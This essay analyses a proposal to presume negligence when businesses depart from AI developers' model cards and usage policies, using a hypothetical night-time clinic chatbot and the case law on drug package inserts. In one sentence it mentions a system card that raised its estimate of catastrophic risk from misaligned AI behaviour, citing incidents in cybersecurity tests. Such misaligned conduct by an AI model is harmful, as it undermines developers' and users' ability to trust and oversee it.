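# Model cards and usage policies as a legally enforceable standard of care

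## The documents, the parties and the proposed rule

Companies that train large AI models publish documents describing what a model is for, how it did in tests, where it fails, and what customers may not do with it. One proposal in American tort law (the law under which an injured person claims compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury) would give those documents the weight that some courts once gave to the package insert, the prescribing information that comes with a medicine. In those courts, a doctor who departed from the insert and injured a patient had to explain the departure or risk losing the case. Similarly, under the proposal, if a business departed from an AI developer's documents and injured someone, the court would presume that the business had been negligent unless it could explain the departure.

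The developer here is the company that trains the model and publishes its documents. The deployer is the business, professional or public body that uses the model for or on other people. The injured person is usually neither, and often has never heard of the developer.

### Three kinds of document

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record of its test results and limitations. Its "Intended Use" section lists the main uses, the intended users and the uses that are out of scope, an idea the researchers took from warning labels on food and toys. Their sample card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity recommends it as a support for human moderators and adds, "Not intended for fully automated moderation." The developer writes the card and decides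 how broadly to draw the intended use. The card's intended readers included engineers, policymakers, organisations thinking of adopting a model, and people affected by one, who might use the card "to pursue remedies", though the paper did not say which. By 2024, the comparison with medicines had reached official language. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), published by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, sorted the uses on a model card into "on-label" and "off-label", where off-label uses are those the developer does not intend but can predict.

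A system card is a much longer report. The name first referred to an account of how several models work together in one product, but leading developers now use it for the report on safety tests, known failures and safeguards that they publish with a new model. Anthropic's newest pair of Claude models dates from 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable so that anyone can use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews system cards, discusses the new card's chapters on biological threats, hacking ability, safeguards, and the model's safety when it acts through other software in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the previous version's card, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very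 low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That finding matters more to a government or a safety researcher than to a clinic manager deciding who should check the night's messages.

The usage policy will be more useful to the clinic manager. It sets out what the developer's customers may not do and what precautions they must take. Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, including the rules for high-risk uses in health and finance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its products, including businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider. In eleven areas, including credit and immigration, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation "must meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual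 who might rely on it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The individual must also be told that AI produced the advice.

The medical entry covers diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, and interpreting symptoms for triage. It doesn't cover general information about how a treatment works, or help in understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. If a patient asks in one message what a tablet does and whether to stop taking it because they now feel dizzy, the review rule applies only to the second question.

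### What the deployer has agreed to

The usage policy is the only one of the three documents that is normally a term of the deployer's contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate it by name, along with a list of supported regions and some service-specific terms, but do not name the system cards. A deployer therefore breaches its contract if it skips a review that the usage policy requires, but not if it only ignores a warning in a system card.

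It has broken that promise to the developer, though, and the remedies belong to the developer. Anthropic may suspend the customer's access. The customer must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to use that violates the policy, and pay any resulting judgment. The patient is not a party to the agreement, and in ordinary contract law she cannot sue on it unless the two companies meant to give her that right. The usage policy can therefore help her only through tort law, as evidence of how a careful deployer behaves.

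### A clinic at night

Suppose a network of outpatient clinics uses a model to answer messages that patients send through its website after closing time. The developer's documents list this as an intended use, provided a qualified person reviews any medical recommendation before it goes out, in the same terms as Anthropic's clause. When the network meets that condition, it is making a documented use of the model, meaning a use that the developer's documents name as intended, under the conditions they state.

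For some months a nurse reads each draft and sends it. She approves nearly everything and patients complain about the wait, so the network takes her off the night shift and lets the replies go out directly. Each reply is still labeled as AI-written. At one in the morning, a woman who takes a blood thinner writes that she has stomach pain and that her stools have turned black. The model answers that indigestion is the likely cause and that she should book an appointment. She is bleeding internally and reaches hospital a day late. She survives with lasting damage and sues the clinic network.

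### Negligence, and why the dispute is about breach

Her claim is in negligence, the part of tort law that deals with carelessness, and she has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the network owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach: it fell short of the standard of care, meaning the conduct that the law requires of a person or business in those circumstances.
3. Causation: the breach brought about her injury.
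4. Damage: she suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

Nobody will seriously dispute that a clinic owes its patients a duty of care, and the hospital's records will prove the damage. Causation is harder for her to prove than it looks. She must show that a nurse who read the exchange would probably have sent her to hospital that night. The usage policy requires somebody to review the reply, but it does not establish what the reviewer would have noticed, so she will need a medical expert on that point however a court treats the policy.

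The remaining element is breach. The jury has to decide what a reasonable clinic network would have done about its night-time messages. In an ordinary malpractice case, an expert from the same field testifies about what competent practitioners do. Here the practice is new and clinics differ, so there may be no settled approach for an expert to describe. A written precaution from the company that built the model looks like a ready substitute for that testimony.

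It cannot be the whole answer, for a reason that American courts usually trace to *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by the federal appeals court in New York in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio bulletins had forecast the weather, and other tugs had taken shelter in time. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers, and could point out that hardly any tug line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held their owner liable all the same. What a trade commonly does is usually prudent, he reasoned, but a whole trade may lag behind in taking up a new and available device, and in the end the courts decide what care requires. (Strictly the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy. Lawyers have long read it as a case about negligence.)

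Custom informs the standard of care but does not set it. If every clinic network in the state had dropped its night reviewer, that would help the defendant but would not rule out liability. The same reasoning limits the patient's case, because if the habits of an entire trade cannot set the standard, one supplier's written instructions are unlikely to do so on their own. Medicine is a partial exception, since many states have let physicians' customary practice largely determine what the law expects of a doctor. The network's lawyers may therefore argue that taking a nurse off the night shift was a medical judgment, while the patient's lawyers may argue that it was an ordinary staffing decision.

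### Five weights for a departure

A court has several options between ignoring the usage policy and treating it as law, and they differ in how they distribute two burdens, both of which start with the patient as plaintiff. The burden of producing evidence requires a party to offer some evidence on a given point. If the party offers none, it loses the point, and the judge need not ask the jury about it. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the jury has heard all the evidence and cannot decide. In a civil case, the plaintiff must normally show that her version is more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

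| Weight of the departure | What the patient must produce on breach | What the clinic network must produce | If the network produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible | Other proof of the standard, usually an expert | Nothing about the policy | The jury never hears of the policy |
| Some evidence | The policy, the departure, and other proof strong enough to reach a jury | Nothing | The jury may weigh the policy with the rest; the policy alone would not get her to a jury |
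| Prima facie evidence | The policy and the departure | Nothing, at its own risk | The jury may find a breach, and may also decline to |
| Rebuttable presumption | The policy and the departure | Evidence that it acted with reasonable care | The jury must find a breach |
| Negligence per se | A safety statute or regulation, its violation, and proof that it protects people like her from this kind of harm | An excuse that the law recognises | The violation settles breach |

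A judge might exclude the policy altogether because it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, or because a private company's terms seem irrelevant to what care requires. Courts more often admit private safety codes, such as those of trade associations, as some evidence of the standard of care and let the jury decide how much weight to give them.

Moving from there to prima facie evidence makes a large practical difference. The patient may no longer need an expert on the standard of care, and her case survives the point at which a judge would otherwise end it. The network can still offer no evidence and hope the jury doesn't find a breach. If it does that under a rebuttable presumption, the judge will tell the jurors that they must find a breach, not just that they may. Courts have not always distinguished the two rules. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), the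 package-insert decision on which the AI proposal relies most, the Minnesota Supreme Court used the phrase "prima facie evidence," but lawyers often describe the case as requiring the doctor to explain himself, which sounds more like a presumption.

Presumptions also come in two strengths. Suppose the network does respond with evidence that its software forwarded any message containing certain danger words to an on-call doctor. In federal courts the general rule, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The network has met that burden, so the presumption no longer applies, and the patient must still persuade the jury that the arrangement was careless. Some states have presumptions that also shift the burden of persuasion, so the network would have to persuade the jury that the arrangement was reasonable. An undecided jury would find for the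 network under the federal rule and for the patient under the other. Anyone who proposes to "presume" negligence ought to specify which kind of presumption they mean, since the choice will decide close cases.

Breaching a usage policy cannot currently count as negligence per se. A legislature has the authority to decide in advance what care requires, and it can delegate that authority to a regulator. A software company has no such authority, so its terms could have this effect only if a statute made compliance with them a legal duty.

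### The argument for a presumption

The proposal aims at the fourth row of the table. Set out as premises, the case for it runs:

1. A developer knows the limits of its model better than any deployer does.
2. It writes those limits down, with the precautions that they call for.
3. A deployer can read the documents before it puts the model to work.
4. A deployer that drops a written precaution is the party best placed to explain why.
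5. So when a deployer departs from the documents without explanation, and the departure causes the harm that they warned of, a court should presume that the deployer was negligent.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three premises without the fourth. They establish that the clinic network had access to good advice, but there can be sound reasons for not following good advice. Moving a burden onto the network is justified because any such reasons are in its own files and staff meetings, which the patient cannot easily access.

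The first premise has decent support. A developer sees its model used by a great many customers, while a clinic network sees only its own patients. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its usage policy reflected misuse the company had observed over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. But safe deployment also depends on things the network knows, including its patients, its staffing and what happens to a message after the model has answered it. Under the contract, the customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use, "including where human review is appropriate". The network's lawyers would cite that clause to the jury. The patient's lawyers would reply that the usage policy already requires human review for medical recommendations, and that the network agreed to both documents. The patient's argument seems stronger, since the specific rule would be pointless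 if the general one let every customer opt out of it.

The second premise is weaker. The review clause applies to all of Anthropic's products, whichever model is behind them, so it cannot by itself be a report of a weakness that testers measured in this model. It may reflect what Anthropic has learned about medical advice from language models in general. It may also reflect ordinary legal caution, because violating the policy is one of the events that oblige a customer to cover Anthropic's losses, and this gives Anthropic a motive for strict rules that is unrelated to test results. The premise also assumes that today's documents are good enough to judge deployers by, which is an open question. Mitchell and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a model card is only as useful and accurate as its creator is honest.

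The network can hardly object to having to read the usage policy, since it accepted that policy as a condition of service. It has a stronger objection to having to read a system card, which it never agreed to and which may have little to do with medicine.

The presumption also applies only when the harm is one the precaution was meant to prevent. Anthropic introduces its high-risk rules by pointing to effects on a person's health, legal rights or finances, and a patient who acts on bad medical advice fits that description. If the same patient had been harmed because a hacker stole her messages, the nurse's absence would be irrelevant and no presumption would arise. Compliance does not create the opposite presumption, so a network that kept its nurse on the night shift but had her approve two hundred replies an hour could still lose. A network can also overcome the presumption by explaining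 why it departed from the precaution. If the network had tried the change at one clinic, compared the model's replies with the nurse's corrections, and found that she altered almost nothing of medical importance, it would have evidence to put before a jury. In the example, it had only her approval rate and the complaints about waiting.

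## Package inserts as proof of malpractice

The presumption in the AI proposal is modeled on a malpractice case that began with an ear infection. In June 1965 Helen Mulder went to Frank Mork, a general practitioner in Minnesota, with an infected left ear. When penicillin failed, Mork tested a culture against fifteen antibiotics and found that chloromycetin, made by Parke Davis, worked best. He prescribed four capsules a day for four days. The infection kept returning, in one ear and then the other, and by early October he and a colleague had prescribed the drug four more times. In January 1966 Mork discovered that she was bleeding in her arms, legs and breast. Her bone marrow was failing, and she died on 29 January.

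Parke Davis had printed a warning that the drug could cause serious and even fatal blood disorders, after short courses as well as long ones. The company advised doctors to use it only for serious infections that less dangerous drugs could not treat. It called blood tests during treatment "essential", but warned that doctors could not count on them to reveal marrow damage in time. Mork testified that he knew the warning and had chosen not to follow the recommended dosage. The case against him was that he had prescribed too little to cure the infection, which prolonged the patient's treatment with a dangerous drug, and that he had not run the blood tests.

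The trial judge took the case away from the jury and found for both defendants. On appeal, Justice Otis's opinion in *Mulder v. Parke Davis & Company* (1970) cleared the manufacturer, because the doctor, Mork, admitted knowing the warning that the manufacturer was accused of failing to get to him. The claim against Mork went back for a new trial. Otis remarked that doctors were reluctant to testify against one another, and that none of the plaintiff's three medical witnesses was in active practice. One of them, Abraham Falk, who had spent most of his career as chief of staff at a veterans' hospital, testified that a doctor who did not know chloromycetin well should follow the manufacturer's advice. The trial judge struck the answer out. Otis thought he was wrong to do so, since the manufacturer has "a far better opportunity than the ordinary practitioner" to learn how to use its own product.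 If a manufacturer had prescribed a dosage, testimony that the doctor had not followed it was enough "to require him to explain the reason for his deviation".

The Minnesota State Medical Association asked the court to clarify this, and in December 1970 the court issued the version that other courts quote. It applies where a manufacturer's recommendations to doctors cover four things:

1. The conditions under which to prescribe the drug.
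2. The disorders that the drug is meant to relieve.
3. The precautions to take.
4. The dangers of using it.

A doctor's departure from such recommendations is then prima facie evidence of negligence, if competent medical testimony shows that it caused the patient's injury or death. The doctor must disclose his reasons. A jury will usually decide whether those reasons are good enough, but the court said an explanation might sometimes clear a doctor outright unless another medical witness rebutted it.

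The court never settled what should happen to a doctor who keeps silent, so lawyers can read the rule as creating either prima facie evidence or a presumption. The rule was also wider than the case required, because the plaintiff had both the printed warning and Falk's testimony that careful Minnesota doctors took white-cell counts before, during and after treatment with chloromycetin.

Someone suing over an AI model would have some trouble applying the list of four, because AI developers tend to spread those items over a usage policy, model card and system card, whereas Parke Davis had put them all in one warning.

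### "Clear and explicit"

Minnesota narrowed the rule six years later. Tina Lhotka was born six or seven weeks early and unable to breathe on her own. She had severe, permanent brain damage. Her family blamed the drugs that the obstetrician, Donald Larson, had ordered during and just after labour. The jury found for him, and the family appealed because the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors about the 1970 rule.

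In *Lhotka v. Larson* (1976), Chief Justice Sheran held that a departure from a drug manufacturer's recommendations was prima facie evidence of negligence only where the recommendations were "clear and explicit". He found no clear departure in the doses given to Tina's mother. The instructions for Seconal, a sedative, advised against injecting it when the fetus was premature, but she had swallowed hers. The instructions for Phenergan, another sedative, called for at least halving the dose of any barbiturate given "in the presence of" Phenergan. Seconal is a barbiturate, but she had taken it almost three hours before the Phenergan, and the manufacturer's instructions did not cover that sequence.

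Four justices dissented. Larson's brother and partner had admitted that Seconal is chemically the same whether swallowed or injected. The dissenters would have let the jury decide whether a prudent doctor, reading the warning about injections, would have realised that it also applied to the oral form. They also drafted a jury instruction for the new trial they wanted. Under it, jurors could treat a manufacturer's clear recommendations as the professional standard, and could find a breach unless the doctor persuaded them that his departure was justified. That would have put the burden of persuasion on the doctor, which the 1970 opinion had not clearly done.

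The majority read the instructions much as lawyers read a statute, while the dissenters read them as a doctor might. Under the majority's approach, much depends on the wording. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person "must meaningfully review" medical recommendations is explicit enough to count against a clinic network that has nobody reviewing them at night. If the network instead had a nurse spend ten seconds on each reply, its lawyers could cite *Lhotka* to argue that "meaningfully" is not a clear instruction.

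### The courts that followed Minnesota

The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Ohligschlager v. Proctor Community Hospital* (1973), a case about injecting the drug Sparine into a vein. South Dakota's supreme court did the same in *Mueller v. Mueller* (1974), and a federal appeals court took a similar view of Texas law in *Haught v. Maceluch* (1982).

Their main reason was that manufacturers know more than doctors do about dosage. In the New York Appellate Division's *Paul v. Boschenstein* (1984), a patient had received more of the drug Talwin than its insert's recommended maximum of 360 milligrams a day. The judges reasoned that manufacturers run the experiments that establish a safe dose, and doctors have to rely on the results. They adopted the Minnesota rule, which meant the patient did not need an expert to prove breach, but they dismissed her claim because no medical witness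 had testified that the extra Talwin caused her illness.

Manufacturers of the same drug do not always give the same warnings, though. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Callan v. Nordland* (1983) concerned a woman who lost her hearing after fourteen months on neomycin, an antibiotic that both Upjohn and Eli Lilly sold. Upjohn's warning mentioned reported cases of deafness and recommended hearing tests for anyone on long treatment. Lilly's was milder and recommended the tests only for patients with liver or kidney disease. The doctor argued that Upjohn's warning should not count against him because he had meant to prescribe Lilly's version. But he had ordered the drug by a name that could mean either, and the pharmacist first filled the prescription with Upjohn's, the only brand in stock. The court upheld the use of Upjohn's warning, so the evidence against the doctor depended partly on which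 brand the pharmacist stocked. It also upheld verdicts totalling $265,000.

The rule also tended to protect manufacturers. Bexis, a defence lawyer who writes under that pen name and co-founded the Drug and Device Law blog, points to a passage in *Mueller* according to which manufacturers were being held liable for injuries only when doctors had followed their recommendations. If a doctor departed from them, the manufacturer could avoid liability and the doctor would bear the loss. The same had happened in *Mulder*, where Parke Davis was out of the case and Mork faced a second trial.

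### The majority rule

Most courts have declined to go as far as Minnesota. In *Richardson v. Miller* (2000), Judge Koch, writing for the Tennessee Court of Appeals, cited four decisions for the prima facie rule and ten for a weaker rule, under which the jury may see the insert but the patient must also produce an expert on the standard of care.

In *Ramon v. Farr* (1989), a doctor had injected a mother with the anaesthetic Marcaine about an hour before she gave birth. The parents asked the judge to instruct the jury that the manufacturer's recommendations were prima facie evidence of the standard of care. The judge refused, and the Utah Supreme Court agreed, holding that inserts were "some evidence" for jurors to weigh together with expert testimony. New Jersey's supreme court reached a similar result in *Morlino v. Medical Center of Ocean County* (1998), warning that using inserts without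 expert testimony "could transform drug manufacturers into judges of acceptable medical care".

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, then rejected the Appellate Division's 1984 rule in *Spensieri v. Lasky* (1999). The case involved a 29-year-old woman whose doctor had raised the estrogen in her birth-control pills. Within a month, according to LSU Law's case brief *When is the PDR hearsay?*, she had a stroke that left her quadriplegic and unable to speak. She offered the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, an annual volume that reprints package inserts, as sufficient proof of what her doctor should have done. Judge Wesley held that the book was hearsay when used that way and could not establish the standard of care by itself. In *Hyman & Armstrong v. Gunderson* (2008), Kentucky's supreme court described the majority view as being that an insert is relevant and useful but "not the sole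 determinant of the standard of care".

*Thompson v. Carter*, a 1987 Mississippi decision, is harder to classify. The court declined to treat a departure from the insert as a prima facie case of negligence, but a Louisiana court later cited the decision as supporting the prima facie rule. In a subsequent Louisiana case, *McCorkle v. Gravois* (2014), Chief Judge Whipple noted that *Thompson* shifted the burden of persuasion to the doctor, who had to give a sound reason for the departure. On Whipple's reading, Mississippi rejected Minnesota's phrase but imposed a heavier burden on doctors than Minnesota had, so whether a court used the words "prima facie" is only a rough guide to what doctors had to prove.

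In a survey of the cases, Bexis concluded that most jurisdictions admit inserts, usually with expert testimony, and Koch found that virtually every court to consider the question had thought them relevant. The survey doesn't support some defence lawyers' view that most courts are stricter, including that of Hudson (2024), who wrote on the same blog that it is "now the majority view" that inserts should not be admitted as substantive evidence of the standard of care.

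### Specific prohibitions and general warnings

Louisiana's courts have tried to separate precise instructions from general ones. In January 2010 Wayne Gravois, a family doctor, gave Harvey McCorkle samples of the sleeping pill Lunesta and told him to call if he had any problems. McCorkle shot himself after the fourth night. Three doctors on a review panel thought that the drug had probably led him to take his own life, but that Gravois had met the standard of care. The family's expert eventually agreed with the panel about the standard, and admitted that he gave his own patients "way less instruction" than the insert recommended.

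That left the family with the insert, in which the manufacturer advised doctors to tell patients to read a medication guide. The guide listed hallucinations and suicidal thoughts among the possible side effects. Gravois had not given McCorkle the insert, and the family argued that he should have told McCorkle to read the guide.

Whipple accepted that a manufacturer's document might sometimes be enough without an expert, and looked at three earlier Louisiana cases in which patients had relied on one with some success. One manufacturer had restricted a drug to certain times in the menstrual cycle. Another had listed the patient's condition as a contraindication, meaning that the drug's risk clearly outweighs any benefit. The third had specified which size of staple to use in a surgical stapler. In each case the alleged conduct directly contradicted the instructions, so jurors could recognise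 a breach as well as an expert could. Lunesta's insert had no contraindication for a patient like McCorkle, only a general warning about depressed patients who take sedatives, and the family lost.

The distinction is sensible, because a flat prohibition leaves less to judgment than a list of side effects does. It is less convincing as applied to McCorkle, because telling a patient to read the guide is a definite act, and a juror could easily work out whether a doctor had done it. Not all Louisiana judges accept the distinction, either. Another of the state's appeal courts held in *Deroche v. Tanenbaum* (2013) that a manufacturer's insert alone cannot establish the medical standard.

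Under Whipple's approach, the requirement that a person review a medical recommendation before it reaches the patient would resemble the stapler instructions, because it specifies an act and when to do it. A system card's statement that a model sometimes underestimates the urgency of symptoms would be more like the Lunesta warning.

### Four reasons for the majority rule

The Tennessee case shows that a court can give a drug's label substantial weight without letting it decide the case. In June 1993, Cynthia Richardson went into labour five weeks early. Her doctor, James Miller, gave her terbutaline, an asthma drug that obstetricians lawfully and commonly used to stop contractions. The label warned against that use and listed reduced blood flow to the heart among the dangers. Richardson refused a third dose because of chest pain, and Miller then ordered a pump to deliver the drug under her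 skin. Two days later she had a heart attack. The trial judge kept the label from the jury, which found for Miller.

Judge Koch ordered a new trial because the jurors should have seen the label. (Judge Cantrell, dissenting, thought the label was irrelevant to the issues the parties had tried.) But Koch also held that the label could not prove a breach by itself, for four reasons. Most of them reappear in Justice Montgomery's opinion for the Arizona Supreme Court in *Francisco v. Affiliated Urologists* (2024), and Justice Bolick's partial dissent contains some of the best replies to them.

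David Francisco was 66 and had taken corticosteroids for about forty years. After a urological procedure, his doctor prescribed the antibiotic Cipro without discussing its risks, and tendons ruptured throughout his body. Cipro carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require, about tendon rupture and nerve damage. The full text identified older patients with a history of corticosteroid use as at higher risk, and the insert told doctors to warn them. Francisco sued over the failure to warn, but he offered no expert testimony on the standard of care and lost.

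**The manufacturer would set the standard.** Tennessee's malpractice statute requires proof of what the defendant's profession accepts as practice, and Arizona's is similar. If an insert alone could prove that, Koch reasoned, a drug company would be taking the profession's place. The natural reply is that a doctor who only has to explain a departure from the insert is still free to depart from it. Bolick wanted only an explanation from Francisco's doctor, and thought the ones already offered might well be good enough to win. He also pointed out a drawback of leaving everything to the profession. The urologists' association had approved Cipro for patients like Francisco, and the two experts his lawyer contacted would not testify against the doctor. Arizona law required an expert from the same specialty, so a pharmacologist could not take their place. The majority answered that two attempts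 were not many.

Bolick's reply answers the general worry about drug companies, but it is weaker against a statute that sets the standard of care by the profession's practice. The AI proposal has an advantage here because no malpractice statute protects a bank or letting agency that departs from a usage policy, and one would protect a clinic network only if its night staffing counted as a medical judgment.

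**Jurors cannot interpret an insert without help.** Manufacturers write inserts for doctors, and the inserts can be very long. The *Petition for Review* (2023) by Francisco's doctor and his practice says the Cipro insert is 52 pages long. Bolick answered that the passage at issue was short, prominent and perfectly intelligible to a layperson. That answers the concern about vocabulary, but Montgomery made a better argument, that the warning could not account for the particular patient. Francisco was unusually fit for his age and allergic to another antibiotic. A juror may understand every word of a warning and still not know when a competent doctor would set it aside. Usage policies are written in plainer English than drug labels, so most of the difficulty for jurors would be in knowing when it is reasonable to depart from them.

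**Manufacturers write inserts for other purposes.** They have to satisfy the FDA, and they want to promote the drug and limit their own liability. The FDA stated in a 1972 rulemaking proposal that it did not intend labels to impose liability on doctors who depart from them. Mixed motives arguably should reduce an insert's weight without eliminating it, and Koch himself called labels the primary way of ensuring that doctors use a drug safely. The FDA also negotiates the wording with the manufacturer, which limits how far a company can go in protecting itself. Bolick relied heavily on the FDA's role. He agreed with the majority that ordinary small-print warnings were inadequate, and defended only the boxed warning, because the FDA had required and approved it.

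Of Koch's reasons, this one is the most damaging to the AI proposal, because Bolick's reply cannot be used to defend it. Anthropic has an interest in strict rules that shift losses to its customers. Negotiation with a regulator might offset that interest, but no regulator negotiates the wording of Anthropic's usage policy.

Nobody can cross-examine a package insert, so the Richardsons planned to call Mario Gaudino, an employee of the manufacturer, to explain where the warning against using terbutaline in labour had come from. The defence could then have asked him what evidence supported the warning. A plaintiff in an AI case could try to call someone from the developer, although a witness who helped draft a general rule on human review may have little to say about a particular clinic's patients.

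### Iowa and the hearsay rule

In November 2024 the Iowa Supreme Court treated the lack of cross-examination as a reason to exclude an insert from the trial entirely. Dr. Jill Goodman had tried twice to deliver a baby with forceps and had then used a vacuum device. The baby had a fractured skull and brain damage. The device's insert listed a failed forceps attempt as a contraindication under the words "Do not initiate vacuum". The jury awarded $97 million (Laird, *Malpractice case resulting in $97 million verdict sent back*, 2024).

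Justice David May's opinion in *S.K. v. Obstetric & Gynecologic Associates* (2024) ordered a new trial, and all six participating justices agreed with its reasoning on the insert. The insert was hearsay because the plaintiff offered the manufacturer's written statements to prove that they were true. Iowa's exception for trustworthy hearsay applies only where the hearsay is better evidence than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. Justice May thought that the plaintiff's own experts were better evidence, because they could discuss this particular birth and answer questions, and that the plaintiff could also have called someone from the manufacturer. The exception for directories, price lists and similar compilations did not apply either, because a warning is an opinion about risk, not a plain fact of the kind they list.

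On that last point, May relied on a federal case that is closer to the AI proposal than most of the drug cases. In it, a supplier had tried to tell other businesses what not to do with its product, as a usage policy does. A polypropylene manufacturer had warned in a safety data sheet against using the material in human implants. Another company made a medical device with it, and an injured patient wanted the jury to accept the warning as true. The federal appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the sheet, describing the warning as an opinion the manufacturer had issued out of self-interest.

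The Iowa insert's clarity would have helped the plaintiff in Louisiana, but in Iowa it made the error more serious. Witnesses had cited journal articles reporting that using a vacuum after forceps increased the risk to a baby. Only the insert prohibited the practice outright, and the jurors had it with them in the jury room. The plaintiff's lawyer had told them to read it and said they did not have to be doctors to understand it.

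May dealt with the older decisions, including *Mulder*, *Ramon* and *Richardson*, by observing that they had not discussed hearsay. That is a fair point, and it leaves the hearsay question open in many states that have long admitted inserts. Mississippi's supreme court and an Ohio appeals court have allowed such material under the hearsay exception for compilations, while the District of Columbia's highest court has refused to do so.

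A patient suing a clinic network in Iowa might still be able to introduce a usage policy to show that the network knew about the precaution or had promised the developer to take it. Neither purpose requires the jury to believe that the developer was right, so the hearsay rule would not bar the policy. But a presumption of negligence treats the developer's view of what care requires as correct until the network answers it, which is very close to the use of the insert that *S.K.* forbids.

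## Departures from a label: medicines, pesticides and aircraft

James Miller broke no law when he gave Cynthia Richardson terbutaline to stop her early labour, although the drug's label warned against that use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, for a purpose, patient or dose that its label does not cover. Farmers have much less freedom to depart from a pesticide's label, pilots have almost none to exceed an aircraft's operating limits, and vets may depart from a drug's label only on set conditions. The AI proposal is therefore modelled on the field where users may depart most freely from the maker's text. That makes it harder to defend, because a presumption of negligence works best where most departures are careless, and off-label prescribing is often good medicine.

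### Free to prescribe, less free to promote

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the FDA through clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for each intended use. The FDA approves the drug for those uses but does not generally regulate how doctors then use it. Congress wrote this freedom into law for medical devices. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the federal food and drug law limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe "any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition or disease". The same section leaves in place any existing ban on promoting unapproved uses.

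Section 396 covers only devices, though lawyers often cite it when they discuss drugs. Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs off-label rests on court decisions and the FDA's long-standing position. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), Judge Chin of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit collected some of the FDA's statements. In a 1982 bulletin, the FDA told doctors that unlabelled uses could be "appropriate and rational in certain circumstances". In a 2009 draft guidance, it accepted that an off-label treatment might be the medically recognised standard of care. In that case, a doctor who follows the label may have to justify doing so.

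The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of devices in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a case about bone screws that surgeons had put into patients' spines. The manufacturer, AcroMed, had twice asked the FDA to clear the device for spinal surgery, and the FDA had twice refused. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, AcroMed then split the device into plates and screws and asked to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA agreed in February 1986. Some 2,300 lawsuits followed, and in many of them patients claimed that the companies had deceived the FDA about the intended use.

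Chief Justice Rehnquist held that federal law displaced the claims of fraud on the FDA. He wrote that off-label use of devices was an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating products without interfering in medicine. He also worried that if fifty states' courts could second-guess what companies had told the FDA, some companies might not seek clearance for devices with valuable off-label uses, and others might send the FDA "a deluge of information" that it neither wanted nor needed. The facts suggest another problem with relying on labels. If the patients were right, AcroMed named arms and legs on its label because the FDA would clear that use, and the choice had little to do with where the company expected surgeons to put the screws.

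Manufacturers do not have the same freedom as doctors. Selling a "misbranded" drug is a crime, and a drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks adequate directions for its intended uses. The FDA infers those uses from what the company and its representatives say and do, including their advertisements and sales talk. If a sales representative recommends an unapproved use, the FDA can treat it as an intended use, which makes the drug misbranded because its labelling has no directions for that use. Judge Livingston, who dissented in *Caronia*, gave the example of a hardware store, which may sell turpentine but not in bottles labelled as a cure for every sore.

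The FDA explains the reasons for this restriction in its guidance on off-label information, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). A drug proven safe and effective for one use may not be safe or effective for another, and the approval process gives companies a reason to run trials to find out. If a company could advertise a drug for any use once one use was approved, it would have much less reason to test the others. Doctors are in a different position because they choose treatments for particular patients, who may differ from the people in the trials or may already have tried every approved drug.

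The guidance also gives an example of how badly a profession can go wrong without a trial. Doctors once widely believed that drugs to suppress minor heart-rhythm abnormalities after a heart attack would help patients survive. The drugs did suppress the abnormalities, but when the National Institutes of Health ran a controlled trial, patients who took them died at about two and a half times the rate of those who did not.

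*Caronia* tested the limits of the restriction on promotion. Alfred Caronia was a salesman for Xyrem, a powerful central nervous system depressant. The FDA had approved it for certain patients with narcolepsy and required a boxed warning. In October 2005, Caronia told a doctor who was secretly recording him for the government that Xyrem could also be used for chronic pain, fibromyalgia and daytime fatigue. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce.

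Two of the three appeal judges threw out the conviction on free-speech grounds. Chin reasoned that if doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug off-label, keeping truthful information about such uses from them does little to protect patients and may lead to worse decisions. Livingston dissented, arguing that prosecutors had used Caronia's words only as evidence of what the company intended the drug for, which the First Amendment allows. She thought the majority had put the whole drug approval system in doubt. But the decision covers only truthful promotion of lawful off-label uses, and the government had not argued that Caronia's statements were false or misleading.

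Chin listed other ways the government could limit the risks of off-label use, and noted that doctors and manufacturers can both face malpractice or negligence claims over it. On this view, tort law is one reason the freedom to prescribe is tolerable. It does not follow that a court should presume negligence whenever a doctor uses that freedom.

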